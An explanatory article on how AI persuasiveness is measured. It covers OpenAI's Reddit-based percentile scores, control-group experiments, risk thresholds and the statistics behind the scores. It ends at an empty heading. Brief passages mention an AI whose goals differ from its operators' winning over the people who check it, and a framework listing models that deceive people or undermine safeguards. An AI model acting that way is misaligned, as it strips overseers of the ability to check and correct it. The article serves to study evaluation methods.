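# Persuasiveness evaluations of large language models: how percentile rankings against humans are measured and what they show

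## How can anyone measure how persuasive a language model is?

Persuasiveness evaluations test how well a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can change what people think or do. AI companies run them on new models, and academic researchers run them as experiments with paid participants. Many compare the model with people who attempt the same task. The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), a report on the tests and safeguards for a new model. It places four OpenAI models at roughly the 80th to 90th percentile of humans for persuasive argument. That percentile means little unless the reader knows which humans it refers to and what OpenAI counted as persuasive.

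Developers have practical reasons to measure persuasiveness. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an early test, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, in April 2024. It explained that persuasion is a human skill against which one can track a model's progress, and that people could misuse a persuasive model to spread disinformation or talk others into acting against their own interests. Fraud is the clearest example, because a scam needs somebody to talk to each victim and a model removes the need to hire that person. Political influence campaigns have had the same shortage of labour. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) warn of both uses in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They add that, even without human misuse, an AI system whose goals differ from those of its operators might win over the people whose job is to check it. OpenAI treated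 persuasion as one of the risk categories for o1, alongside help with biological weapons, and scored the model "medium".

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as influence that shapes a person's beliefs or actions and that the person could, at least in theory, resist. This separates it from coercion, which uses threats or incentives that nobody could refuse. Persuasion can be rational or manipulative. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's ability to decide for herself. Deception is a type of manipulation in which the persuader (the person or model trying to change someone's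 mind) instils a false belief. A persuader can also manipulate someone without lying, for example by working on their guilt or fear.

Some writers define persuasion more narrowly. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses the word only for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as something different. El-Sayed and colleagues concede, however, that the two are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good scientific evidence for exercise and also shames the client about his body.

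The distinction still matters for deciding what counts as harm. On the account that El-Sayed and colleagues adopt, the process of manipulation itself wrongs a person, whatever the outcome, because it bypasses her reasoning. Honest argument doesn't wrong her in this way, but it can still end badly. For example, a carer may accept sound reasons for giving a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

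A high persuasiveness score therefore does not show whether the persuader used fair methods. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested a Google model. They call how far people moved "persuasive" efficacy rather than manipulative efficacy, because one conversation can mix good arguments with underhand ones, and they count the manipulative tactics separately.

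### One persuadee, before and after

The most common academic method is to ask people the same question before and after an attempt to persuade them. Suppose Ruth signs up for a paid online study that follows a slightly simplified version of the procedure that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used. She sees a policy, such as free bus travel for everyone under 25, and rates her agreement at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, which makes her a mild opponent. The software then randomly assigns her a chat partner. Hers is a language model instructed to argue for the policy, but nobody tells her whether she is chatting with a human or a machine. They go back and forth half a dozen times over about 15 minutes. Ruth then rates the policy again, this time at 52.

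She has moved 12 points, but the model may not deserve the credit for all of them. People who answer a question twice often give two different answers, because their attention wanders or because they have had a moment to think. So the researchers also need a control group: people who rate the same policy, chat with an AI about some neutral subject, and rate the policy again. Suppose that Ruth is typical of those who met the persuasive model, and that the control group also started at 40 on average and finished at 42. The effect of the persuasive conversation is then

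(52 − 40) − (42 − 40) = 10 percentage points.

A percentage point, or pp, is here one point on the 0–100 scale. Because the two groups started level, comparing their final answers gives the same result, 52 − 42 = 10. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, define the effect as this difference in final answers, as does the UK AI Security Institute, the government body where several of them work. Ten points is realistic, since the paper's experiments, with nearly 77,000 British participants, found effects of 8.6 to 11.8 pp for the leading models of early 2025. Simon compares a shift of that size to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer, chatting with the barman, and leaving lukewarm about beer but still preferring white wine.

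The subtraction estimates the average effect on a group, but not the effect on Ruth, because nobody can know what she would have answered after a chat about gardening. The same average can also come from different patterns of change. An effect of 10 pp could mean that everybody moved 10 points, or that one person in five moved 50 and the rest didn't move.

Even with a control group, participants' guesses about what the researchers want can distort the results. Ruth has spent a quarter of an hour hearing the case for free buses, so she may guess which answer the researchers are hoping for. Someone in the control group, who talked about gardening, gets no such hint. Anthropic worried that some participants in its own test may have felt obliged to overstate how much they had changed their minds. One check is to survey participants again much later. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did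 this five to ten months after the conversations, the AI effect had shrunk from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp. They argue that politeness to a researcher would hardly last that long. This is a fair argument about the remaining 1.9 pp, but it leaves open how much of the original 12.9 pp was politeness.

Three technical terms come up in nearly every experiment of this kind. Random assignment means that chance alone decides who meets the persuader and who goes into the control group, so the two groups do not differ systematically before the conversation begins. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* describes preregistration as posting the study design and planned analyses before seeing any outcomes, then reporting all of those analyses, which stops the results from influencing the choice of method. A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate, calculated by a method that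 would capture the true value in 95% of valid uses over the long run, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (2016). For example, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues put the effect of elite competitive debaters at 8.3 percentage points, with an interval from 6.8 to 9.7. The interval shows roughly how precise the estimate is, but it does not mean that the true value has a 95% chance of lying between those two numbers, and it does not account for flaws in the study's design.

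### The four choices behind every test

Ruth's experiment depends on choices about the outcome, the format, the human baseline and the control group. Researchers who choose differently can reach quite different conclusions about how persuasive the same model is.

The outcome is whatever the researchers count as success. OpenAI asked human evaluators to read an argument and grade it from 1 to 5. This measures perceived persuasiveness, which is how persuasive a reader judges a message to be, even if the reader's own opinion doesn't change. Ruth's two answers measure attitude change. A stricter test is whether people act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, gave participants the chance to sign a real petition with their own name and email address, and to give money to the organisation behind it. Liu, Salvi and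 colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had persuaders steer people towards right or wrong answers in a quiz. The quiz takers were paid for correct answers, so they earned less if they were persuaded to choose a wrong one.

The petition experiments give little evidence that these outcomes rise and fall together, so the one that is easiest to measure may not be a good substitute for the rest. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues compared 15 versions of the AI conversation (five models, each with three kinds of conversation). They found a correlation of 0.05 between how much a version raised support for a petition and how much it raised signing, which is practically no relationship. Fifteen versions are too few to rule out a link, but a second experiment, with eight persuasion strategies, also found no significant link. In that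 experiment, the strategy that changed attitudes most was the least effective at getting people to sign.

Comparing effect sizes can be misleading when studies use different units. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) asked for agreement on a five-point scale and then collapsed the answers into support or no support. Their average effect of about 20 pp on an immigration question is therefore a rise in the share of people who support the policy. This measure would count Ruth as a new supporter because she crossed the midpoint, but it would not count a neighbour's move from 10 to 45. So it would be a mistake to compare that 20 with Ruth's 10 and conclude that one model is twice as persuasive as the other.

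Evaluators must also choose between static messages and conversations. A static message is a fixed text that the persuadee reads without being able to reply, such as the arguments of about 250 words in Anthropic's test. In a conversation, the persuader can answer objections. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested the same models in both formats. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message (a gap of 2.9 percentage points), and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive (3.6 percentage points). A static test is a reasonable imitation of a leaflet or a social media post, but it underestimates how persuasive a chatbot can be to someone who talks to it.

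A model's ranking against people depends heavily on the human baseline, meaning the human-made messages or human persuaders it is compared with. OpenAI used replies that Reddit users had already written. Anthropic paid participants to write arguments and promised a bonus to the most persuasive, but these writers had no particular expertise. Liu and colleagues point out that people with nothing to gain are a weak baseline and can make a model look better than it is, so they paid their human persuaders for success. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested people of widely varying skill, from random members of the public to the winners of a persuasion tournament, elite debaters and professional canvassers. On the same task and against the same kind of control group, the random members of the public moved persuadees by 4.7 pp, while the debaters moved them by 8.3 pp. A model with an effect of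 6 pp would therefore count as better than humans in a study that used the public and worse than humans in one that used debaters.

Campaign material can also serve as the baseline. Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with campaign-style videos of 30 to 60 seconds, a realistic baseline because campaigns buy short advertisements. But the chatbot conversations had a median of seven turns, so both the persuader and the format differed. The comparison therefore cannot show whether a human would have done just as well by chat.

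The control group provides the baseline for measuring persuasion. Chen and colleagues showed theirs a video unrelated to politics, and Liu and colleagues had theirs take the quiz alone. Anthropic had its control participants read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and found almost no change of opinion. This suggests that careless clicking had little effect, but it doesn't show how much opinions on the main test's topics would change without an argument. People hold firm views about when water freezes, but their views on one of those topics, ethical guidelines for space exploration, could easily drift between two askings. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards that leaned towards one side, so their effects show what a conversation with the model adds to slanted reading, and the full effect of the conversation could be larger.

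OpenAI calculates its percentile by comparing readers' grades for the models' replies with readers' grades for replies from Reddit. This method has no control group because it does not measure a change.

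## How did OpenAI rank its models against Reddit users?

The percentile grew out of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a safety policy that set out how the company would test new models for catastrophic risks and what it would do if a model scored badly. Catastrophic risks were those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm many people. Persuasion was one of the four risk categories, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act on their own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently written that he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*.

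### The four risk levels

OpenAI argued for tracking persuasion because models could make it much cheaper to produce. Strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human work, such as a one-to-one conversation on a doorstep or a highly polished podcast, but a model that can match such work can produce it at almost no cost. OpenAI therefore defined each level by the kind of human persuasion that a model would make cheap, whether as fixed text or in conversation.

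| Level | What the model can produce | What the 2023 rules allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Content about as persuasive as a low-quality article | Release |
| Medium | Content about as persuasive as typical human efforts, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source or a conversation with a randomly assigned person | Release |
| High | Content as effective as a "country-wide change agent" | Further development, but no release |
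| Critical | Content that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | No further development |

The rules applied to a model's "post-mitigation" score, its rating after OpenAI had added safeguards. OpenAI compared a "medium" model to a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce that could be useful to both scammers and get-out-the-vote campaigns. It said a "high" model could dramatically affect elections, and a "critical" one would be a weapon for controlling nation-states and extracting secrets.

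The threshold between "medium" and "high" mattered most, because OpenAI could not release a model above it. It was also hard to test. Experimenters can measure the effect of an op-ed or a conversation with a stranger. But OpenAI's table gives no example of a country-wide change agent, and such a person's influence presumably depends a good deal on fame, position and years of repetition, which an online study cannot reproduce. OpenAI itself called its thresholds speculative.

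### GPT-4o against human writers and voices

In August 2024 OpenAI published the system card for GPT-4o, which included one study of how persuasive the model was in text and another of how persuasive it was in speech. In the text study, participants gave their opinions on political topics after reading GPT-4o's articles or talking to a GPT-4o chatbot. OpenAI compared the results with those for articles by professional writers. Overall the model was no more persuasive than the professionals, although it beat them in three of twelve comparisons. This put the text version marginally into "medium" under thresholds OpenAI had set in advance.

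The voice study had over 3,800 participants, all in US states where forecasters considered the Senate race safe, presumably to avoid influencing a close race. Some listened to an audio clip of GPT-4o or a human, and others talked with one of them. OpenAI then measured how far their hypothetical party preferences shifted. The AI clips had 78% of the human clips' effect, and the AI conversations had 65% of the human conversations' effect. When OpenAI surveyed the participants again a week later, the effect was 0.8% for the AI conversations and −0.72% for the AI clips, a slight shift in the opposite direction. At the end, OpenAI played participants clips for the opposing side to undo any remaining persuasion. It rated the voice version "low".

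Both studies measured participants' own opinions, and the voice study checked whether the change lasted. A month later, OpenAI was using a different kind of test that did not require anyone to change their opinion.

### The ChangeMyView test, step by step

OpenAI (2024) introduced the new test in its September system card for two models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The test draws on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with 4 million members. A user, known as the original poster, states an opinion with reasons, and other users try to change the poster's mind. OpenAI's example is a post arguing that guests should take their shoes off by default, because shoes carry dirt and germs and hosts find it uncomfortable to ask. When a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta". The forum is therefore a public record of arguments that persuaded real people, and researchers had already studied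 it for years.

OpenAI's December 2024 card for the full o1 model describes the same procedure:

1. OpenAI collected existing posts from the forum.
2. It collected "existing persuasive human responses" as the baseline.
3. It prompted its models to write replies that would persuade the original poster.
4. Human evaluators read the post with either a human reply or an AI reply, and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5 according to a rubric that OpenAI had written for the purpose.
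5. OpenAI collected 3,000 of these evaluations and compared the grades of human and AI replies.

The percentile-of-humans score is the probability that a model reply, picked at random, gets a higher rating than a human reply picked at random:

score = 100 × P(M > H),

where M is the rating of the model's reply and H the rating of the human's. OpenAI says that one can roughly read this as the model's percentile among humans. If graders preferred the model's reply in 85 of 100 such random pairings, the model would be at the 85th percentile.

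The original poster takes no part in the rating, so the score reflects perceived persuasiveness, not attitude change. OpenAI could have used deltas to identify the human replies that had changed someone's mind, but there was no equivalent for the AI replies because OpenAI did not post them on the forum. University of Zurich researchers did post AI replies there in a separate experiment, without telling the forum's members.

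### Which humans?

OpenAI describes the human baseline in two ways that do not obviously agree. In the second step it collects *persuasive* human responses, but it defines the score by comparison with a *randomly selected* human response. Most likely, OpenAI first chose a pool of persuasive replies and then drew from it at random. OpenAI does not say in the card what made a reply persuasive enough to enter the pool. It could have been a delta, many votes from other users, or the judgement of OpenAI's staff.

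What a score of 85 means depends on which human replies were in the pool. If every reply had earned a delta, the model was compared with arguments that had each changed somebody's mind, and 85 would understate how it ranks among everyone who replies on the forum. If the pool was close to a cross-section of the forum, it would include hurried and bad replies, and 85 would be much less impressive. In either case, the humans are not a sample of the general public, since they chose to spend time arguing on a forum set up for argument.

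OpenAI also does not explain who the evaluators were, whether they knew that some replies came from a machine, whether they already agreed with the post, or how it treated ties, which must be common with only five grades. The card does not address whether the models' training data included some of the posts and the replies that won deltas. This is possible because the human replies came from the open web, and OpenAI trains its models on web data.

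The 3,000 evaluations are also hard to interpret without knowing how OpenAI divided them. The September chart covers six versions of its models. If OpenAI split the evaluations evenly among those six and the human replies, each group would have had about 430. If the grades were also independent of one another, chance alone could move a score near 50 by about four points in either direction.

### The scores, and how they changed

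The September card has a chart with exact scores. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, scored lowest, at 50.2, which put it level with the Reddit users. GPT-4o scored 78.1. OpenAI tested o1-mini and o1-preview with and without the extra safety training it gives models before release. o1-mini scored 69.5 with the training and 68.4 without it, and o1-preview scored 81.8 with it and 75.7 without it. So the safety training did not make the models' replies less persuasive.

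In December OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, o1, o1-preview and o1-mini were all "within the top ∼ 80–90% percentile of humans". OpenAI explained in brackets that this meant an 80–90% chance that evaluators would find a given reply from one of these models more persuasive than a human one. The wording is confusing because the top 80–90% of humans, read literally, would include nearly everybody. In January 2025 OpenAI repeated the test for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, and the *o3-mini system card* placed GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini in the same range.

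Ars Technica reported more precise figures under the headline *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users*: GPT-3.5 at the 38th percentile, o1-mini at the 77th and o1 in the high 80s. The 82 percent in the headline corresponds to o3-mini. The headline also refers to users when the score compares replies, an easy mistake to make when the score is called a percentile of humans.

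| Model (release version) | OpenAI's card, September 2024 | Figures in Ars Technica |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50.2 | 38 |
| o1-mini | 69.5 | 77 |
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | – |
| o1-preview | 81.8 | – |
| o3-mini | – | 82 |
| o1 | – | high 80s |

Two models appear in both columns. GPT-3.5, an old model, dropped 12 points, and o1-mini gained more than seven. OpenAI warned in December that results might differ slightly from September's because it had switched to a newer GPT-4o and to the final version of o1-preview, but that does not explain these two changes. A harder or easier set of human replies would have moved both scores in the same direction, so something else probably changed as well, such as the posts, the evaluators or the prompts that OpenAI gave the models.

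o1-mini scored 19 points higher than GPT-3.5 in the September figures and 39 points higher in the later ones. Newer models beat GPT-3.5 in both sets of figures, but a difference of a few points between two system cards could easily come from the test rather than from progress in the models.

### From a percentile to "medium"

OpenAI reserved the phrase "clear superhuman performance" for models above the 95th percentile, and reported that none had reached it. It rated o1-preview, o1-mini, o1 and o3-mini "medium" for persuasion and gave almost the same reason each time. The model writes arguments about as persuasive as human text on the same topics, but does not outperform top human writers.

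That summary doesn't fit the score well. If evaluators prefer the model's reply to a human's more than 80% of the time, the two are not similarly persuasive by this measure. The test also didn't compare the models with a separate group of top human writers. OpenAI seems to have inferred that such writers are more persuasive from the gap between the models' scores and 95.

The 95th-percentile threshold is also separate from the framework's threshold between "medium" and "high". A model could beat 97% of forum replies without coming close to being a country-wide change agent. It could also score below the 95th percentile and be dangerous in some other way, for example by talking to the same lonely person every evening for a year. In the o1 card, OpenAI described its results as a lower bound on the risk and acknowledged that repeated interactions over weeks or months might have effects that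 its tests missed.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of its own staff, set the rating by weighing the percentile alongside other test results, which OpenAI called "indicators". To be cautious, the group gave o1 the same rating with and without safeguards. The tests used a near-final version of o1, which changed only slightly before release, according to the web edition of OpenAI's card.

GPT-4o's results show how much the choice of baseline affected the comparison. The model roughly matched professional writers on political topics in August, then beat most Reddit replies in September. OpenAI rated it "medium" both times, which is defensible, but a reader who saw only the September result would think much more highly of the model.

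### Political messages, model against model

Besides the Reddit test, OpenAI ran one on short political messages for social media. Evaluators saw messages from two different models, written from the same prompt and for the same side, and chose the more persuasive one. The prompts called for a range of tactics, including sarcasm, disparagement, logical argument and writing designed to go viral. The result is a model's win rate against GPT-4o, so 50% is a draw. In its overview of the tests, OpenAI described this one as a comparison with humans as well as with other models, but the procedure it set out compares only models.

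In September the release version of o1-preview won 53.9% of its match-ups, and o1-mini won 46.8%. OpenAI pointed out that the models had ranked in much the same order on the Reddit test, with o1-preview first and GPT-4o next, and took this as a sign that both tests were robust.

By December the order on political messages had changed. The newest GPT-4o beat o1-preview, o1-mini and the version of o1 without safety training, which had a win rate of 47.1%. The release version of o1 has no score because OpenAI had trained it to refuse political persuasion, and it wouldn't write the messages. Less than two months later, OpenAI reported in the o3-mini card that o1 beat GPT-4o with a win rate of 53.3%, while o3-mini lost to GPT-4o.

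OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o, which may be part of the explanation. In December, it noted that the newest version took more account of data on what users prefer. Such a model could plausibly do well when people are asked which of two messages they prefer. But all these results are within a few points of 50%, so the test gives little reason to think that o1's improved reasoning made it much better at writing political posts.

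The refusal is arguably the more important result for anyone worried about misuse. A high score on the Reddit test shows what a model can write when it complies with a request, but not whether the model on sale will comply when a campaign requests political propaganda. Refusals also don't remove the ability, so anyone who gets around them can still use it.

### GPT-4.5 and a change of approach

When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, its system card included neither a Reddit percentile nor a win rate for political messages. OpenAI based the model's "medium" rating on two games in which one AI model tries to get money or a codeword out of another.

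OpenAI wrote that it was reconsidering how to assess real-world persuasion risks. It argued that these risks depend not only on the ability to write persuasively, but also on how somebody personalises the material, how widely they distribute it, and how people come across it over time. The influence operations that OpenAI had caught on its own platform often used repeated exposure or emotional reliance.

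This criticism is fair to the ChangeMyView test, in which a stranger grades a single reply once. But it is a weaker argument for keeping the remaining games, in which no human is being persuaded. OpenAI's voice study from the previous August had come closer to what the company now said it wanted, since it used real participants and followed up with them after a week.

### Why persuasion left the framework

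On 15 April 2025 OpenAI replaced the policy and removed persuasion from it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify for tracking, a risk now has to meet five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable route from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
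- **Severe:** the harm would mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could have caused it on that scale, or at that cost, with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the harm is felt at once, or nobody can feasibly undo it.

OpenAI states that persuasion does not fit these criteria, but not which of them it fails. "Net new" is an unlikely candidate, because it covers cost, and falling cost was the whole argument for tracking persuasion in 2023. Severity is a likelier one, because a stolen election is a grave harm but does not by itself kill thousands of people or destroy hundreds of billions of dollars. However, OpenAI defined catastrophe in much the same way in 2023, so on this reading persuasion never quite qualified for tracking. Persuasion may fit the measurability criterion least well. After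 a year of testing, OpenAI had a score that compared replies on a forum, and no way to use it to estimate the chance of a swung election.

OpenAI's stated reason is more general: it believes that many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, OpenAI said it would instead rely on its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, which bars the use of its products to manipulate political views. It would also restrict the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and continue to investigate misuse, including covert influence operations. The framework itself adds that OpenAI continues to study how persuasive its models are and how they affect users' emotional well-being, and that OpenAI supports efforts to label AI-generated content through an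 industry body called C2PA and proposed state laws in Florida and California.

The new policy also dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI said had played no operational role. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that the company was ending its persuasion tests when recent models had already reached "medium".

Goldman and Kahn's Fortune article, *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), includes written comments from several critics of the change. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake at a time when language models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings and other institutes, argued that OpenAI was ignoring context, since persuasion can be an existential danger to a child, someone who knows little about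 AI, or people living under an authoritarian government. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, worried about a pattern of companies giving a risk less priority just as their systems begin to approach it.

An AI safety researcher with no ties to OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, found the decision reasonable. The researcher thought that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release, that it is a vaguer danger than a chemical attack or a cyberattack, and that terms of service can deal with malicious uses.

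These positions conflict less than they seem to. Radsch is objecting to the severity criterion, which counts deaths and dollars across a whole society and so leaves out harm to one vulnerable person. The anonymous researcher is right that the existing tests were poor, and OpenAI is right that monitoring can detect repetition and mass distribution, which a laboratory test cannot. But monitoring covers only what people do on OpenAI's own platform, and it starts only after release, so people can't use it to learn in advance that the next model is much more persuasive than the last. Poor tests are a reason to build better ones, as outside researchers were already doing. That same year, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 against control groups.

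The 2025 framework still mentions deception in its list of capabilities that OpenAI wants to research but does not yet track. The list includes a model's ability to carry out a long attack on its own, including by tricking people where necessary, and its ability to undermine its safeguards, including by deception. It does not include persuading voters or consumers.

Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could not have released a model rated "high" for persuasion until it had reduced the risk. The 2025 rules removed that restriction, and no persuasion result can now block a release. OpenAI's commitment to publish test results for major releases now covers only the tracked categories, which exclude persuasion, so the framework no longer requires it to score new models' persuasiveness as a percentile of humans.

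## What does a percentile-of-humans score mean statistically?

OpenAI's percentile is an existing statistic called the probability of superiority, which is the chance that a random draw from one group exceeds a random draw from another. Here, every model reply is paired with every human reply, and the percentile is the share of pairs in which the model's reply has the higher grade. Ruscio and Gera (2013), in *Generalizations and Extensions of the Probability of Superiority Effect Size Estimator*, recount that McGraw and Wong named the statistic the "common language effect size" in 1992. Its appeal is that people can understand it without knowing any statistics. For example, if you pick an American man and an American woman at random, there is a 92% chance that the man is taller.

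The counting of pairs goes back further, to the Mann–Whitney test of 1947, which uses only the order of the observations to check whether two groups differ. The test's statistic, U, is the number of pairs that one group wins. With n_M model replies and n_H human replies,

P = U / (n_M × n_H).

Medical researchers use the same quantity to judge diagnostic tests (Ho and Reardon, 2012, *Estimating Achievement Gaps from Test Scores Reported in Ordinal "Proficiency" Categories*). They call it the area under the ROC curve, and it gives the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient has a higher test result than a randomly chosen healthy one.

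### Ties

Two people's heights almost never tie, but grades from 1 to 5 often do. Suppose that graders give these marks to a large number of replies (the numbers are invented):

| Grade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human replies | 10% | 25% | 35% | 20% | 10% |
| Model replies | 0% | 5% | 20% | 45% | 30% |

A model reply with a 4 beats every human reply with a 1, 2 or 3, which is 70% of them. A 5 beats 90%, a 3 beats 35% and a 2 beats 10%. Weighting these by how often the model gets each grade gives its chance of winning:

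P(M > H) = 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.35 + 0.45 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.66.

The chance of a tie is

P(M = H) = 0.05 × 0.25 + 0.20 × 0.35 + 0.45 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.10 ≈ 0.20,

and the human reply wins the remaining 14% of pairs.

If ties count for nothing, the model scores 66. The more common practice is to give half a point for each tie:

P(M > H) + ½ P(M = H) = 0.66 + 0.10 = 0.76.

In *A Critique and Improvement of the CL Common Language Effect Size Statistics*, Vargha and Delaney (2000) proposed a version of the measure for scales with only a few values, and Ruscio and Gera calculate it with half credit for ties. A third option is to leave out tied pairs, as in the formula used in *Not normal*, a simulation study of effect sizes. That would give 0.66 / (0.66 + 0.14), or a score of 83. The same grades can therefore produce a score of 66, 76 or 83, depending on how ties are handled.

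Giving ties half credit ensures that a model exactly as good as the humans scores 50. If the model in the table had the same grades as the humans, about 24% of pairs would tie, and the model would score only 38 without half credit.

Leaving ties out also gives equal groups a score of 50, but it can exaggerate a difference when the scale is coarse. In *The Success-Odds*, Brunner (2020) compares two medical treatments with five measurements each and rounds the measurements more and more coarsely. He chose the numbers so that the half-credit score stays at 68 throughout. After the coarsest rounding, 64% of pairs tie and the worse treatment never wins. Leaving out ties would then give a score of 100, while giving them no credit would give 36. Brunner is criticizing a related measure, the ratio of wins to losses. He objects that an effect should not grow because the measurements have become less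 precise, and that such a measure can be manipulated.

OpenAI's definition, read literally, gives no credit for ties. GPT-3.5's score of 50.2 in September 2024 would then put it ahead of the Reddit users, but under either of the other two rules it would be level with them. With no credit for ties, a model as good as the humans could also get the later score of 38. Changing how ties are counted cannot alone explain the shifts between the two sets of scores, because no switch among these three rules would both lower GPT-3.5 by 12 points and raise o1-mini by seven.

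### From a score to an ordinary percentile

Someone at the 82nd percentile for height is taller than 82% of people. A model's score of 82 is an average over all its replies, so its typical reply isn't necessarily at the 82nd percentile. In the invented example, a model reply graded 4 beats 70% of human replies and ties with 20%, so counting ties as half puts it at the 80th percentile. A 5 is at the 95th percentile, a 3 at about the 52nd and a 2 at about the 22nd. The average of these positions, weighted by how often the model gets each grade, is 76, which is the half-credit score. *Distributed non-disclosive validation of predictive models by a modified ROC-GLM* (2022) likewise expresses the area under the ROC curve as an average of such positions, which statisticians call placement values.

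When the model is ahead, this average is usually lower than the percentile of its typical reply, because a poor reply can fall far down the ranking but no reply can score above 100.

The size of the gap depends on how the grades are distributed. The simplest assumption is that the grades for human and model replies both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread. Cohen's d is the distance between the two average grades, measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one reply's grade and the average for its group.

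Now subtract the quality of a random human reply from that of a random model reply. On average the difference is d. Its standard deviation is √2 rather than 1, because both replies vary. The model wins whenever the difference is above zero, which happens with probability

P = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point x standard deviations above the average. The model's *average* reply, on the other hand, beats a share Φ(d) of human replies, because now only the human reply varies. The documentation for a statistics package, easystats' *Convert Standardized Differences to Common Language Effect Sizes*, lists both formulas.

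In the height data that Ruscio and Gera cite, men and women differ by a d of 2.00. A random man is taller than a random woman 92% of the time, but the average man is taller than about 98% of women.

Ho and Reardon convert the probability back to an effect size using d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(P). A score of 82 gives d = 1.41 × 0.915 = 1.29. Since Φ(1.29) is 0.90, the model's average reply is at about the 90th percentile of human replies.

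| Score | d | Percentile of the model's average reply among human replies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 70 | 0.74 | 77 |
| 82 | 1.29 | 90 |
| 88 | 1.66 | 95 |
| 95 | 2.33 | 99 |
| 99 | 3.29 | 99.95 |

On these assumptions, if a model scored 95, OpenAI's threshold for superhuman performance, its average reply would beat 99% of human replies. A model whose average reply beat 95% of human replies would score only 88. Ars Technica put o1's score in the high 80s, so o1 may already have been close to the 95th percentile, in the ordinary sense, of the human replies in OpenAI's pool.

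These conversions are approximate. Ho and Reardon's formula for d works even if the two groups have different spreads, as long as some rescaling of the grades would make both distributions normal. But converting d to a percentile requires equal spreads. If the model's replies varied half as much as the humans', a score of 82 would put its average reply at the 85th percentile instead of the 90th. A five-point scale adds further error. In the invented example, the model's typical reply, graded 4, is at the 80th percentile, whereas the normal formula gives the 84th.

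### Ranking replies is not ranking people

OpenAI ranked individual replies, not the people who wrote them, although "percentile of humans" sounds like a ranking of people. The same person can write both good and bad replies.

The difference matters even more in experiments that measure attitude change. Suppose that human persuaders move persuadees by 5 points on average and that a model moves them by 13, an advantage of 8 points. Results vary widely from one conversation to the next, with a standard deviation of 20 points, mainly because some persuadees are much more stubborn than others. With these invented numbers, a random conversation with the model produces a bigger shift than a random conversation with a human with probability

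Φ(8 / (20 × √2)) = Φ(0.28) = 0.61.

The model could be a better persuader than nearly every human even though it wins only 61% of conversations. Its percentile depends on how much human persuaders differ in their true averages, meaning the average shift each would achieve over a very large number of conversations. If these averages have a standard deviation of only 1 point, a human would need to be 8 standard deviations above the human average to match the model, and practically nobody is. If the standard deviation were 10 points, the model would outrank only 79% of humans. The standard deviation among real persuaders seems to be small. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate it at about 0.7 points.

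A score of 82 on a Reddit test is ambiguous in the same way. If all the variance in human scores came from differences between writers, the model's average would beat that of about 90% of writers. If only a quarter of it did, the model's average would beat that of more than 99%. To find out which is closer to the truth, evaluators need several replies from each writer. They also need to decide how to treat prolific writers, who would otherwise count many times in the human pool.

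Disagreement between graders also affects the score. Suppose each reply has one grader, and half of the variance in grades comes from graders' differing tastes. If the evaluators averaged grades from many people for each reply, most of that noise would disappear, and a score of 82 would rise to about 90 for the same replies.

### The human pool, the size of the effect and the ceiling

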